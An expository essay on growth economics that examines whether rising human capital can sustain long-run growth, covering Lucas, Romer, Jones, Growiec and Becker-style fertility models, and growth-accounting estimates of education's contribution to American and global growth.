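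Jones's best argument that θ is well below 1 is that a θ of 1 would require children whose parents have twice as much human capital to learn twice as much per hour. He allows that children of educated parents may learn somewhat more, but he knows of "essentially no evidence" that they learn twice as much. He also points out that if θ were 1, countries with more schooling should keep growing faster than others, which historical data can test.

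Jones's argument makes θ = 1 look unlikely, but it doesn't establish how far below 1 the true value is. Doubling a person's skill raises what they learn in an hour by 87 percent if θ is 0.9, and by 41 percent if θ is 0.5. Learning less than doubles in both cases, but the consequences over a few centuries are very different.

Children may also learn more per hour than earlier generations for reasons unrelated to their parents' skill. A student can now learn in a few months the calculus that took Newton years to work out. This gain comes from a larger stock of ideas, so it belongs to χ, the feedback from ideas to skill, not to θ. Growiec similarly argues that if schooling becomes more efficient over time, average skill can grow despite death, but that technological progress is then the real source of growth.

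### Does anything have an exponent of exactly 1?

Jones's doubts about skill are part of a broader argument called the linearity critique, which Jones's *Growth and Ideas* traces to the 1960s. The name refers to the linear equation, one with an exponent of exactly 1, that any model of steady growth needs somewhere. Solow thought such an equation very unlikely.

*Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities* (Growiec, 2010) sorts growth models by which quantity they make linear. Some use physical capital, while Uzawa and Lucas chose skill, Romer chose ideas, and Jones chose population.

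Jones defends his choice in two ways. First, population growth is a historical fact, so one can take it as given and ask what it implies for incomes. Second, he argues that population growth is linear by nature in a way that the growth of capital, skill and ideas is not, because reproduction comes down to cell division. Each cell becomes two, so the number of new cells is proportional to the number already there.

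Solow was not convinced. In a 2003 comment that Growiec quotes, he argued that birth rates probably depend on population size, that fertility in rich societies is a social matter, and that various limits tend to make growth follow an S-shaped curve. Growiec adds that biologists' best models of isolated animal populations also produce this curve, and asks whether people are so different.

Solow has the stronger argument about the long run. Bacteria soon run out of food, and families in rich countries have chosen to have fewer children, which nobody could have predicted from facts about cells. But Jones is right that an exponent near 1 is more plausible for population than for skill, because each couple's children add to everyone else's. Nothing comparable makes a person with twice the skill learn twice as much in an hour.

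In 2007 Growiec proved that the critique applies to every model capable of exponential growth, because each depends on a knife-edge condition, a requirement so exact that an arbitrarily small change in the model can break it. In the 2010 paper he extended the proof to almost any growth pattern specified in advance, including S-shaped curves and growth that slows gradually.

The proof starts with a model that produces the desired path exactly and adds a constant to one of its equations. However small the constant is, the old path no longer satisfies the new equation, so every model that produces the path exactly has others arbitrarily close to it that do not. Growiec also proved that if a model predicts unlimited growth, some tiny change to the model makes the growing quantity become infinite in finite time, and another keeps it bounded.

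Needing an exact exponent therefore does not make Lucas's model worse than its rivals. Growiec thought the equation for population was one defensible place for that exponent, but he also cited empirical work from 2007 and 2008 that supports putting it in the equation for ideas.

His theorem is also less damaging to growth theory than it may sound. It applies to models that must follow a given path exactly and forever, but an exponent slightly off 1 can still produce nearly steady growth for a century or so.

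### Lucas's later work on the flow of ideas

Lucas continued to defend growth through learning, but he changed the mechanism. In *Ideas and Growth*, Lucas (2008) assumed that all knowledge is in the heads of living people. Each person has their own level of productivity and keeps meeting others, adopting the methods of anyone more productive. Average productivity rises because good methods spread.

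In this model, new workers start with no knowledge, and others can learn from a person only while that person is alive. Growth continues only if the rate at which people pick up ideas, multiplied by current workers' average years of experience, is greater than 1. With a rate of 0.065 a year and careers of 45 years, average experience is 22.5 years, the product is about 1.5, and the economy grows. If careers last only 22 years, average experience is 11 years, the product is about 0.7, and growth is impossible. When the risk of death is the same at every age, Lucas's measure of the economy's knowledge grows at the rate of learning minus the birth rate, the same result that Growiec obtained for people who learn entirely from others.

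Lucas tested the model on the earnings of white male heads of household in the 1990 U.S. census who had finished high school but not gone to college. He set its parameters from the spread of their earnings, a working life of 44 years and an American growth rate of about 2 percent. The model predicted the rise in pay with age well until about 55, after which actual pay fell below the prediction. It did less well on inequality, which grows with age in the data but stays constant in the model. The test is informative about how people learn during their careers, but it is not evidence that such learning causes growth, because Lucas had used the growth rate as an input.

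A more basic problem is that nobody in the model discovers anything. Copying can raise productivity only while there is someone better to copy, and Lucas noted that progress would end once someone had reached the highest possible level. He avoided this by assuming a distribution of productivity with no upper limit, which amounts to assuming an endless supply of ideas. A real population is finite, so everyone would eventually catch up with the best unless someone found new ideas.

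Lucas's proof that the economy always settles onto a path of steady growth also contained a mistake. He withdrew the proof in 2010, after Hyun Lee had pointed this out. He had found neither a new proof nor a counterexample.

He and others still built on the approach. Alvarez, Buera and Lucas (2013), in *Idea Flows, Economic Growth, and Trade*, modelled people as learning from those they do business or compete with, so a country cut off from trade also loses contact with the best foreign producers and grows more slowly. Lucas (2015) presented a model in which human capital can account for all observed growth, assuming that people learn more from those who are more productive. Buera and Lucas (2018), in *Idea Flows and Economic Growth*, reviewed a family of theories that give the learner and the intellectual environment separate roles. These models add the social side of learning, which the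 1988 equation left out. But, as with the 1988 model, a good fit does not prove that skill caused the growth.

In Lucas's 2008 model, if extra years at school raise the rate at which people pick up ideas, more schooling permanently raises growth. He admitted that this was not easy to reconcile with a century in which schooling rose enormously. He suggested that people may need more and more schooling to absorb ideas as technology advances, in which case Americans had to keep adding years of school just to keep learning at the same rate.

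## Human capital in models where research drives growth

In Lucas's models, people learn what others already know. Skilled people also discover things that nobody knew, which everyone can then use, so a more skilled research workforce should produce ideas faster. Whether that speeds up growth permanently or only for a few decades depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

### Romer's link between skill and the growth rate

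Romer's model divides a country's human capital between making goods and designing new ones. He used "human capital" as labour economists do, to mean the education and training of particular people, and counted it separately from the physical work any healthy person can do. Researchers in the model can consult every earlier design. A patent on a widget stops rival firms from selling it, but other inventors can still read the patent and learn something useful for a different product.

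Romer's equation for ideas is the idea production function with λ at 1 and β at 0:

growth rate of A = c × R

R is the human capital in research and c is a constant. If R doubles, the growth rate doubles and stays doubled. In the model, an engineer today and one a century ago with the same years of education count as equally skilled. Today's engineer is more productive only because there are many more designs to build on.

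Growth responds even more strongly to a country's total human capital, H, because the share in research rises with the total. Romer's solution is

growth rate = (c·H − k·ρ)/(1 + k·σ)

where ρ and σ describe people's preferences about when to consume, as in Lucas's model, and k depends on how much skill, labour and machines each contribute to output. With k and σ at 1, ρ at 0.02 and c·H at 0.06, growth is 2 percent a year and a third of human capital is in research. Doubling H raises growth to 5 percent. Cutting H to a third of its original level stops growth, because research no longer pays, and Romer suggested that this might help explain why some poor countries hardly grow.

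Romer kept H constant, so growth in the model is steady. If skill rose by 0.5 percent a year and the share in research stayed the same, growth would climb from 2 percent to 3.3 percent after a century and 5.4 percent after two. It would eventually pass any limit, but it would not become infinite in finite time, because ideas do not speed up the growth of skill.

Romer ruled out endless acceleration because people's limited lifetimes must eventually put an upper bound on human capital, H. But H can rise for a very long time before it reaches that bound, and in Romer's equation growth should speed up as it does.

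The other questionable assumption is that β equals 0. Romer admitted that this made unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose it partly for convenience and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking. He noted that if they did shrink, skilled people would move from research into manufacturing and growth would slow.

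### What happened when research expanded

The number of Americans working in research and development rose more than fivefold between 1950 and 1988, while average growth stayed about the same or fell. Ribeiro (2000), in *A Nonscale Growth Model with R&D and Human Capital Accumulation*, takes these figures from Charles Jones, who also argued that delays between research and its results could not explain the mismatch. Romer's equation implies that such an increase should have raised the growth rate of ideas from 2 percent a year to 10 percent. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, extended the objection to skill. Growth did not rise as Americans spent more time learning, although many models imply that it should have.

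*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) modifies Romer's model to fit this evidence. Its most important change is to set β above 0, so that each proportional improvement takes more effort than the last. More research then has a large effect at first, but the effect fades as ideas accumulate.

For example, take an economy with λ at 1 and β at 3, where research effort grows by 3 percent a year and ideas by 1 percent. If the number of researchers suddenly doubles and effort then keeps growing at 3 percent, the growth rate of ideas jumps to 2 percent. It falls to 1.6 percent after 10 years, 1.3 percent after 25 years and 1.1 percent after 50 years. Eventually, the growth rate returns to 1 percent, with the stock of ideas 26 percent larger than it would have been without the doubling.

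A larger research workforce therefore has a growth effect in Romer's model but only a level effect in Jones's. In *Growth*, a review of models driven by ideas, Jones (1998) concludes that population size generally has one effect or the other in all of them, because everyone can use the same idea at once.

Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), in *Endogenous Growth*, disputed Jones's version. They argued that economists multiply powers of research effort and ideas together for convenience, without knowing that research works that way. They tried another function, in which the growth of ideas depends on how easily existing knowledge can substitute for researchers. If it substitutes easily, growth slows but levels off above zero, even with a constant number of researchers. If it does not, growth falls to the growth rate of the workforce. They doubted that measurement could ever show which case is right.

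Their objection is fair about the very long run, and it weakens the claim that growth must end when population growth does. But it does not restore Romer's prediction, because in the case that allows growth to continue, the eventual growth rate does not depend on the number of researchers. A larger or more skilled research workforce still would not make growth permanently faster.

### How much rising skill adds

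Research effort, R, is the number of researchers, N, multiplied by their average skill, h, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of N and h. On a balanced growth path, R^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β, which gives

growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of N + growth rate of h)/β

With a Mincerian return of 6 percent, one extra year of schooling every 12 years raises skill by 0.5 percent a year, close to the American rate for much of the twentieth century. If λ is 1 and β is 3, this adds 0.5/3, or about 0.17 percentage points, to the yearly growth of ideas. For ideas to grow by 1 percent a year, the number of researchers would also have to grow by 2.5 percent a year.

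A lower λ makes the contribution smaller still, only 0.08 points at λ = 0.5. But λ may not apply to skill in the same way as to numbers. A second researcher may chase the same discovery as the first, a problem that doubling one researcher's skill doesn't create. If duplication depends only on the number of researchers, rising skill adds 0.17 points whatever λ is.

The same rise in skill can go with very different histories, depending on β. In the table, the number of researchers is constant, λ is 1, and ideas initially grow by 1 percent a year.

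| Years | β = 0, skill grows 0.5% a year | β = 3, skill grows 0.5% a year | β = 3, skill constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 0.47% | 0.40% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 0.34% | 0.25% |
| 200 | 2.7% | 0.24% | 0.14% |

Rising skill makes growth accelerate when β is 0, but when β is 3 it only makes growth slow less. The growth rate approaches 0.17 percent in the middle column and zero in the right column.

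Growth also takes a long time to rise by the full 0.17 points. If the number of researchers is already growing by 2.5 percent a year when skill starts to rise, a little under half of the increase occurs in the first 23 years and nearly nine tenths within 75. When schooling stops rising, the extra growth fades just as slowly. Skill growth of 0.5 percent a year for 75 years makes researchers about 45 percent more skilled and leaves the stock of ideas about 13 percent larger than it would otherwise have been.

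Skill adds more to growth through ordinary work than through research. People who know more do ordinary work better, which adds the full 0.5 percentage points to the growth of income per person once investment has caught up. The contribution through research is a third as large if a 1 percent rise in ideas raises income by 1 percent.

### Learning as a substitute for population growth

If skill is constant, lasting growth in Jones's model requires a growing population, and birth rates have been falling almost everywhere. Rising skill could sustain growth instead if skill can rise forever, as it does in Lucas's learning equation. From the late 1990s, several economists combined that equation with models of research.

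*A Growth Model with Qualities, Varieties, and Human Capital* (Sequeira, Lopes and Gomes, 2012) traces this work back to *Growth, Welfare, and Trade in an Integrated Model of Human-Capital Accumulation and Research* (Arnold, 1998). Arnold kept the Uzawa–Lucas learning equation but let people spend time on research as well as on work and study.

Funke and Strulik (2000) used the same learning equation in *On Endogenous Growth with Physical Capital, Human Capital and Product Variety* to describe how a poor country might develop in stages. Gómez (2005) sets out their equations in *Transitional Dynamics in an Endogenous Growth Model with Physical Capital, Human Capital and R&D*. At first, people only build machines. As machines become plentiful, the return on them falls until it equals the return on study, and people start to learn. Rising skill increases output and the profit from each existing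 product, until inventing a new one is worth the cost and research begins.

The number of new ideas per year in this model is proportional to the human capital in research and does not depend on earlier ideas, so λ and β both equal 1 in the idea production function. Because the population is constant, ideas grow at the same rate as skill in the long run. When σ is 1, that rate is δ − ρ, the same as in Lucas's model without population growth or an external effect. The productivity of research does not affect long-run growth. If every researcher became twice as inventive, the country would end up richer but would not grow faster in the long run.

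Gómez found mistakes in the original analysis by Funke and Strulik, who had calculated the paths of a developing country and an innovating country separately and then joined them. This made some quantities jump at the join when they should have changed smoothly. Gómez also showed that an economy with arbitrary starting amounts of skill and ideas might not converge to steady growth.

Dalgaard and Kreiner (2001), in *Is Declining Productivity Inevitable?*, assumed that people produce skill by spending part of the country's output on it, rather than by giving up time. A larger population spreads that spending over more people, so skill per person becomes more expensive to maintain. They concluded that population growth is neither necessary for economic growth nor helpful to it.

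*The Role of Human Capital and Population Growth in R&D-based Models* (Strulik, 2005) returns to Lucas's equation but accounts for newborns knowing nothing. In this version, skill per person grows at the learning rate minus the rates of forgetting and population growth. Researchers can invent new products or improve old ones, and each kind of research can help the other. Both advance in proportion to the growth of total human capital, which is population growth plus growth in skill per person. With a constant population, growth continues as long as people keep learning.

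Population growth has conflicting effects in this model. It brings more researchers, but newborns dilute the average level of skill and make that level harder to raise. It may also make families more patient, if they care about how many descendants they have. Strulik (2005), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, put American figures into the model and found that the effects nearly cancel, with each extra percentage point of population growth lowering the growth of income per person by about 0.05 points.

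The same exercise gives another estimate of what skill contributes through research. Strulik set the growth of income per person at 1.75 percent a year, of which research supplies 1.25 points, so skill must grow by 0.5 percent. The workforce grows by 1.44 percent, so total human capital grows by about 1.94 percent. Skill accounts for roughly a quarter of that growth, and therefore about 0.3 of the 1.25 points from research. This is nearly twice the 0.17 points that a β of 3 implies.

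The higher figure is probably too high. Strulik assumed that the number of researchers grows only as fast as the workforce, but a fivefold rise in 38 years is more than 4 percent a year. If research effort grew that much faster than the model allows, each percentage point of growth in effort produced less than the model implies, and so did each percentage point of growth in skill. Sequeira and colleagues also found that steady growth is unstable with Strulik's parameter values, so an economy pushed slightly off the path would usually drift away from it. In their tests, steady growth was stable only when each kind of research helped the other kind more than itself.

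La Torre and Marsiglio's *Endogenous Technological Progress in a Multi-Sector Growth Model* lets population level off, as demographers expect, and gives idea production diminishing returns to both skill and existing ideas. Ideas still grow as fast as skill because the paper sets λ and β equal. In Ribeiro's model, the number of usable designs is proportional to the skill of current researchers, so growth depends on how fast people learn and not on how many of them there are. But the model oddly implies that a country grows faster when it has more production workers per researcher. It also implies, implausibly, that the designs would disappear if researchers stopped work.

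In the models built on Lucas's equation, growth stays exponential because χ is zero, which means ideas do not help anyone learn. Skill grows at a constant rate through study, and the growth rate of ideas then follows from the formula. If the stock of ideas doubled overnight, people would be richer, but students would learn no faster and the long-run growth rate would not change. Dalgaard and Kreiner's 2001 model is a partial exception, because better ideas raise output and output pays for education. Growth is steady there only because the returns to everything people can accumulate balance exactly.

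In these models, research can sustain growth without a growing population if skill can grow without limit. The models take that condition from Lucas as an assumption, so the doubts about whether each generation starts from a higher level of skill apply here too. Ribeiro suggested that parents pass on their knowledge and pointed out that the children of educated parents know more from an early age. But this doesn't show that children's starting skill rises in proportion to their parents' skill.

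### Fewer children with more education

Parents' choices also link population to skill. A family has limited time and money, so parents who want to educate each child well tend to have fewer children. Becker, Murphy and Tamura built a growth model on this trade-off in *Human Capital, Fertility, and Economic Growth* (1990).

Their argument starts with the large amount of time it takes to raise a child, which is worth more to people with higher wages. Education needs educated teachers, and people who have mastered the basics learn advanced material more easily. The return on education is therefore low where few people have any, and it rises as skill becomes more common. As a result, parents have many children and teach them little in a society with little skill, but have fewer children and teach them more as skill spreads.

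A pattern of large families and low education can sustain itself, and so can one of small families and high education. A country below a certain level of skill drifts back to the first, and a country above it moves towards the second. Becker and colleagues therefore gave luck a large role in history, since a favourable shock might push a country over the threshold and a war might push it back.

Growth accelerates while a country moves from one pattern to the other, as education becomes more rewarding and families get smaller. After that, skill grows at a constant rate if the return to education levels off as skill rises, but stops growing if the return eventually falls because people find it harder and harder to absorb more knowledge. Becker and colleagues allowed for both cases but did not consider a return that rises forever. The exponent in their equation for skill is at most 1.

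Oded Galor and David Weil added technological progress to this account in a model published in 2000. In it, a larger and better-educated population improves technology faster. Faster progress makes education more valuable because educated people cope better with new methods. It also makes some of what older workers know obsolete. For most of history, progress was too slow to make schooling worthwhile, and parents used any extra income to have more children. The growing population gradually sped up progress until schooling became worthwhile. Parents then had fewer children and educated them better.

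In Galor and Weil's model, education and technological progress reinforce each other for a while, and growth accelerates. This does not continue forever because the model assumes that each addition to education speeds up progress by less than the one before. It also assumes that parents base their children's schooling on how fast technology is changing rather than on its level, so a large stock of ideas does not by itself keep raising schooling. Once the population stops growing, education and the growth rate both stabilize.

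Under the formula for balanced growth, smaller families restrain growth even when the children are better educated. Suppose that couples who used to raise four children with 5 years of schooling each now raise two with 10 years each, and that a generation lasts 30 years. Before the change, the population and the number of potential researchers doubled every generation, or grew 2.3 percent a year. The new generation is the same size as the old one but, at a Mincerian return of 6 percent, 35 percent more skilled, which is equivalent to growth of 1 percent a year over the 30 years. Growth in research effort therefore falls by more than half, and it falls to zero if the next generation also gets 10 years of schooling.

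Parents could keep it going only by adding more schooling every generation. In 2013, Holger Strulik, Klaus Prettner and Alexia Prskawetz combined research with the trade-off between the number of children and the schooling each receives. In their model, countries with slower population growth can have faster productivity growth because each child gets more education. The three still concluded that growth prospects over the next few decades are much better than models without education predict, even with birth rates too low to maintain the population.

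Huang, in *The Role of Population and Human Capital in Determining the Economic Growth Rate*, uses the same trade-off to explain why economists find so little evidence that faster population growth raises incomes. In Huang's model, income per person grows in proportion to the growth of population and of skill. After birth rates fall, population growth slows and skill grows faster, so their effects largely cancel. This would also help to explain how growth could stay steady while education expanded. But the two effects need not cancel exactly, and the example of the smaller families suggests that faster growth in skill may make up for only part of the lost population growth.

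### The burden of knowledge

More knowledge can also make it harder to become a researcher. Benjamin Jones, who is not the Jones of the growth models above, called this the burden of knowledge in a 2009 paper. Before people can add to a field, they have to learn enough of what others have found. As the field grows, they can study for longer, or they can specialise in a smaller part of it and work with others who know the rest. But longer training leaves fewer years for research, and more specialised researchers can do less on their own.

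Benjamin Jones found in records of American inventors that, over time, they obtained their first patent at an older age, became more specialised, and were more likely to work in larger teams. Doctorates have also become longer, and academics collaborate more, which fits the same pattern.

Longer training leaves researchers with fewer years for research. A researcher who finishes training at 25 and retires at 65 has 40 years for research. Finishing at 30 leaves 35, so a country needs a seventh more researchers to do the same amount of work. If training gets longer by one year per decade, research effort initially shrinks by about 0.25 percent a year. With λ at 1 and β at 3, this lowers the growth rate of ideas by 0.08 percentage points, half of what rising skill adds in the earlier example.

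Subtracting the 0.08 points from the 0.17 would be a mistake, though. Charles Jones's β of 3 comes from comparing research effort with the growth it produced, and anything that made researchers less productive would raise it. The burden of knowledge is therefore probably one reason β is above 0, and an estimate based on that β already includes at least some of the burden's effect.

It also casts doubt on years of education as a measure of research skill. Mincer's formula counts every extra year as a gain of several percent. But if a physicist needs three more years of study than two generations ago to reach the point where new work begins, those years may only have kept the physicist up to date with the field, without making them better at research. Lucas offered a similar explanation for why a century of rising schooling did not speed up growth.

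Knowledge can also make learning easier, as in the example of Newton's calculus. Better ideas let people learn any given subject faster but also leave them with more to learn. The value of χ depends on the net effect, and the trends among inventors suggest that the second effect has been stronger for people at the frontier of research.

Dalgaard and Kreiner describe a related argument by Martin Weitzman, who thought of research as combining existing ideas. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so the number of possible new ideas grows much faster than the number of existing ones. If researchers could follow up every combination, growth would explode. Weitzman argued that people can process only so many of these possibilities, so growth may eventually settle at a constant rate.

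## How much growth rising education accounts for

Economists use growth accounting, rather than growth models, to estimate how much rising skill has added to incomes. It splits measured growth into contributions from capital, labour, skill and a remainder. Since the mid-twentieth century, output per hour and income per person in the United States have both grown by about 2 percent a year, and estimates of education's contribution range from about 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points a year. Much of that range comes from disagreement over whether to credit education with the growth from machines that firms buy when their workers become more skilled.

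### Measuring skill with wages

Economists first group workers by education, and usually by age and sex, then compare the groups' earnings. If employers pay people according to what they produce, a college graduate who earns 60 percent more than a high-school graduate also produces 60 percent more, and counts as 1.6 efficiency units.

A group of 100 workers, 20 of whom have college degrees, supplies 80 + 20 × 1.6 = 112 efficiency units, or 1.12 per worker. If 40 of every 100 workers have degrees 30 years later, the average is 1.24. Average skill has then grown by about 0.34 percent a year, although neither graduates nor other workers have become better at their work. Statisticians call the average "labour quality" or "labour composition".

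The next step is to work out what the extra skill adds to output. The traditional formula is

growth of output per hour = α × growth of capital per hour + (1 − α) × growth of h + remainder

where α is capital's share of income, 1 − α is labour's share, and the remainder is total factor productivity (TFP). If labour's share is 0.6, skill growth of 0.34 percent a year adds about 0.2 points to growth.

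This leaves out an indirect effect. Skilled workers get more out of machines, so firms buy more machines until capital returns to its old ratio to output. If skill grows by 0.4 percent a year and labour's share is 0.6, skill adds 0.24 points directly and the extra machines add another 0.16. The traditional formula counts the 0.16 as a contribution from capital. Fernald and Jones instead rearrange the same production function as

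output per hour = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) × A × h

Capital now appears only as a ratio to output, K/Y, so skill gets credit for the full 0.4 points. Both formulas are correct, but the second is better for estimating how much poorer Americans would be if their schooling had never risen, because firms would also have bought fewer machines.

### From Denison to the official statistics

The first growth accounts measured hours and capital but not skill, and they left most growth unexplained. In *Search for the Sources of Growth*, Moses Abramovitz calculated from Edward Denison's tables that such an account would leave 83 percent of American labour productivity growth between 1929 and 1982 unexplained. Denison reduced the unexplained share in a series of books that began in 1962, by estimating the contribution of education and the gain from workers leaving low-productivity farms.

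Denison assumed that three fifths of the pay gap between more and less educated workers came from education, and the rest from natural ability, energy and other differences. In the example of the 100 workers, a college graduate then counts as 1.36 efficiency units instead of 1.6, and skill grows by 0.22 percent a year instead of 0.34.

Lucas used Denison's figures for 1909 to 1957, in which skill grew by 0.9 percent a year and labour received three quarters of national income. Rising skill, most of it from schooling, therefore accounted for almost 0.7 percentage points of the 2.9 percent yearly growth in total output, which includes growth from a larger workforce.

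Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches introduced a more detailed method in 1967, and American statistical agencies still use a version of it. The method tracks many types of workers and capital separately and weights each by its price. *Educational Attainment and the Revival of US Economic Growth* (Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels, 2018) uses it to attribute nearly 80 percent of American growth since 1947 to capital and labour and only 20 percent to productivity. Solow and Simon Kuznets had found roughly the reverse. One reason for the difference is that Jorgenson and colleagues count research and software as capital, so some of what Charles Jones would call ideas is included in capital instead of productivity.

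A companion paper, *Recent U.S. Economic Performance and Prospects for Future Growth* (Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels, 2018), separates the effects of education, age and sex on labour quality. The table gives yearly growth in percent. The three parts do not add up to the total because each leaves out interactions with the others.

| Period | Education | Age | Sex | Labour quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
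| 1947–1973 | 0.37 | −0.04 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| 1973–1995 | 0.40 | 0.17 | −0.15 | 0.40 |
| 1995–2015 | 0.41 | 0.16 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| 1947–2015 | 0.39 | 0.09 | −0.10 | 0.42 |

Education raised labour quality by about 0.4 percent a year in all three periods. Labour's share in these accounts is about 0.56, so education directly contributed roughly 0.22 percentage points a year, about a ninth of the growth in output per hour. If education is also credited with the extra machines, its contribution was about a fifth of that growth.

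In *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz traced schooling back to Americans born in the nineteenth century. The race is between schools, which supply educated workers, and new technology, which increases demand for them. When demand grows faster than supply, graduates' pay rises relative to everyone else's. Jorgenson and colleagues find that the pay advantage of a four-year degree was stable in the 1960s and 1970s, grew in the 1980s and 1990s, and stalled after 2000. Growth accounting weights workers by their pay, so a larger advantage makes each additional graduate count for more, even if colleges teach what they did before. Some of the growth credited to education therefore depends on technology.

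### Two breakdowns of American growth

Traditional growth accounting leaves a remainder unexplained, which Fernald and Jones attribute to a growing number of researchers. Jones repeated the exercise in 2021 as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Both calculations start from growth of about 2 percent a year, and the table shows the contributions in percentage points.

| | Fernald and Jones, 1950–2007 | Jones, since 1950 |
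|---|---|---|
| What grows | Output per hour | Income per person |
| Capital relative to output | About 0 | 0 |
| Human capital | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Share of people with jobs | Not included | 0.2 |
| Better use of workers and capital | Not separated | 0.3 |
| Research intensity | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Research intensity, the share of workers who do research, contributes more to growth than education does in both breakdowns, and by a wide margin in the first.

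The two figures for human capital differ because they come from different methods. Jones estimated by rule of thumb that skill grew by about 0.5 percent a year, since schooling rose by slightly under one year per decade and each year of schooling raises pay by 5 to 7 percent. Fernald and Jones noted that the same rule, with a return of 6 percent, would give 0.6, but they used an earlier version of the Jorgenson index, which grows more slowly and also reflects changes in the age and sex of the workforce. Their figure of 0.4 is probably the better estimate of labour quality as measured by wages, because the index draws on more information.

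The two breakdowns differ more over ideas, which contribute 1.6 points in the first and 1.0 in the second. Having more people in jobs can raise income per person but not output per hour. The employed share of the American population rose from around 55 to 62 percent, mostly because more women took paid work, and Jones credits that increase with 0.2 points.

Jones also attributes 0.3 points of the remainder to declining misallocation, meaning that workers and capital moved to where they were more productive. The figure comes from work by Chang-Tai Hsieh, Erik Hurst, Jones and Peter Klenow on falling discrimination against women and Black Americans between 1960 and 2010. When a law firm stops turning away capable women, output rises without any new idea or extra schooling. Jones calls the 0.3 very uncertain, partly because other researchers found that the allocation of resources in American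 manufacturing had worsened.

The split between research intensity and population growth depends on how strongly ideas respond to research. Fernald and Jones estimated that response from the growth in the number of researchers. Jones assumed that each 1 percent increase in research effort adds a third of a percent to the stock of ideas. Under that assumption, with a labour force growing by 1 percent a year, research intensity accounts for about 0.7 of the 1.0 points.

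Only population growth can continue indefinitely in these models, because schooling and the shares of people who work and who do research all have upper limits. Jones estimates that more than 80 percent of recent American growth came from changes that must eventually end, and education's contribution may end first.

### The plateau in schooling

In Goldin and Katz's figures, schooling levels off at almost 14 years for Americans born in the 1970s. Jones reports that the shares finishing high school (roughly 85 percent) and a four-year college (roughly a third) have been flat since the 1990s.

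The workforce's average schooling keeps rising long after schooling stops rising among the young, because retiring workers have less education than those who replace them. Suppose careers last 40 years and new workers have four more years of schooling than retiring ones. The average then rises by one year per decade, and if each year of schooling raises skill by 6 percent, skill grows by 0.6 percent a year. If the gap shrinks to one year, skill grows by only 0.15 percent a year. Americans born in 1950, who already had about 13 years of schooling, turned 65 in 2015, so the slowdown should be appearing about now.

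Jorgenson and colleagues projected that labour quality would grow by 0.21 percent a year between 2014 and 2024, adding 0.12 points to economic growth. The companion paper gives the same 0.21 percent for 2017 to 2027, half the 0.43 percent of 1990 to 2015. Even a contribution of 0.12 points matters for public finances, because including it lowers their estimate of federal debt in 2046 from 195 to 187 percent of yearly output.

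So far the official figures show no such slowdown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that labour composition in private business outside farming grew by 0.5 percent a year both from 2007 to 2019 and from 2019 to 2025. In 2024 and 2025 it grew by 0.6 percent. It contributed 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour from 1987 to 2025, and 0.4 points in 2025.

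The pandemic makes the latest average hard to interpret. Labour composition jumped by 2.8 percent in 2020, when businesses laid off their less skilled workers, and fell by 0.8 percent in 2021 as the economy reopened. The published figures imply little or no growth in 2022 and 2023. A similar distortion followed the 2008 financial crisis. Less educated workers lost their jobs at higher rates, which raised the average education of those still employed without anyone learning more.

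The projection may also have been too pessimistic. It assumed that men under 40 and women under 34 would have no more education than people of the same age had in 2014. But in the same data, education among workers aged 25 to 34 stopped rising between 1973 and 1995 and then started to rise again. The official index covers only private business and includes the effect of age, so it does not directly test the projection. Still, its growth of 0.5 percent a year is well above the projected 0.21, and it is too early to say that education has stopped contributing to American growth.

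Another official series gives a much larger figure for educated workers, but it combines growth in hours with growth in skill. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account, 1997–2024* (2026) attributes 0.59 points of the 2.33 percent yearly growth in total output to workers with at least a bachelor's degree, and −0.01 to everyone else. If the population doubled and schooling stayed the same, graduates would still make a large contribution because there would be twice as many of them. The negative figure means that people without degrees worked fewer hours, not that their work reduced output.

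### Education and growth worldwide

Education has probably contributed more to growth in poorer countries, where schooling had more room to rise. Gethin (2025), in *Distributional Growth Accounting*, estimates that education can account for about 45 percent of global economic growth between 1980 and 2019, and for about 60 percent of income growth among the poorest fifth of the world's people.

An earlier version of the work, *Education and the reduction of global poverty* (Gethin, 2023), explains the method. Gethin calculates what incomes would have been if schooling had not improved since 1980. He first removes the extra earnings that people gained from their own additional schooling, then adjusts everyone's wages for the change in the supply of educated workers, using a wage model in the style of Goldin and Katz. When a country has fewer graduates, each one earns more, while less educated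 workers face more competition for the jobs open to them and earn less.

Standard accounts omit the second step, so they miss much of what education does for the poor. A labourer who never went to school can earn more because a neighbour's children went and no longer compete for the same work.

These percentages include gains that education would not have produced by itself. Gethin finds that a significant part of the gains was possible only because new technology raised the return to schooling.

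### What wages may get wrong

All of these estimates assume that differences in pay reflect differences in productivity. Signalling is one reason to doubt this. Employers may pay graduates more because a degree identifies people who were already able and hard-working, whether or not college taught them anything useful. A degree would then raise its owner's pay without raising the country's output.

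If only three fifths of the return to schooling reflects added skill, as Denison assumed, Jones's estimate of education's contribution falls from 0.5 points to 0.3. The other 0.2 points move into the remainder, where they look like new ideas or better use of resources. Growth accounting cannot show which split is right, because the parts add up to the same total growth either way.

Discrimination causes a similar problem. The growing share of women in the workforce slowed the Jorgenson index's growth by about 0.10 percentage points a year between 1947 and 2015, because women earned less than men. Where the lower pay reflected discrimination, the index understated women's skill. When Jones credits falling discrimination with 0.3 points, he assumes that many women and Black Americans had been capable of more productive work than employers let them do, which is hard to reconcile with using their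 pay to measure their skill.

The standard method may also give education too little credit. People may learn from skilled colleagues without paying them, as Lucas argued, and nobody's pay reflects that benefit. Hulten (2017) thinks the usual formula is unsuited to an economy in which skilled workers and equipment depend on each other. A hospital scanner is useless without someone who can read the images, and that person can do little without the scanner, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the diagnosis each produced.

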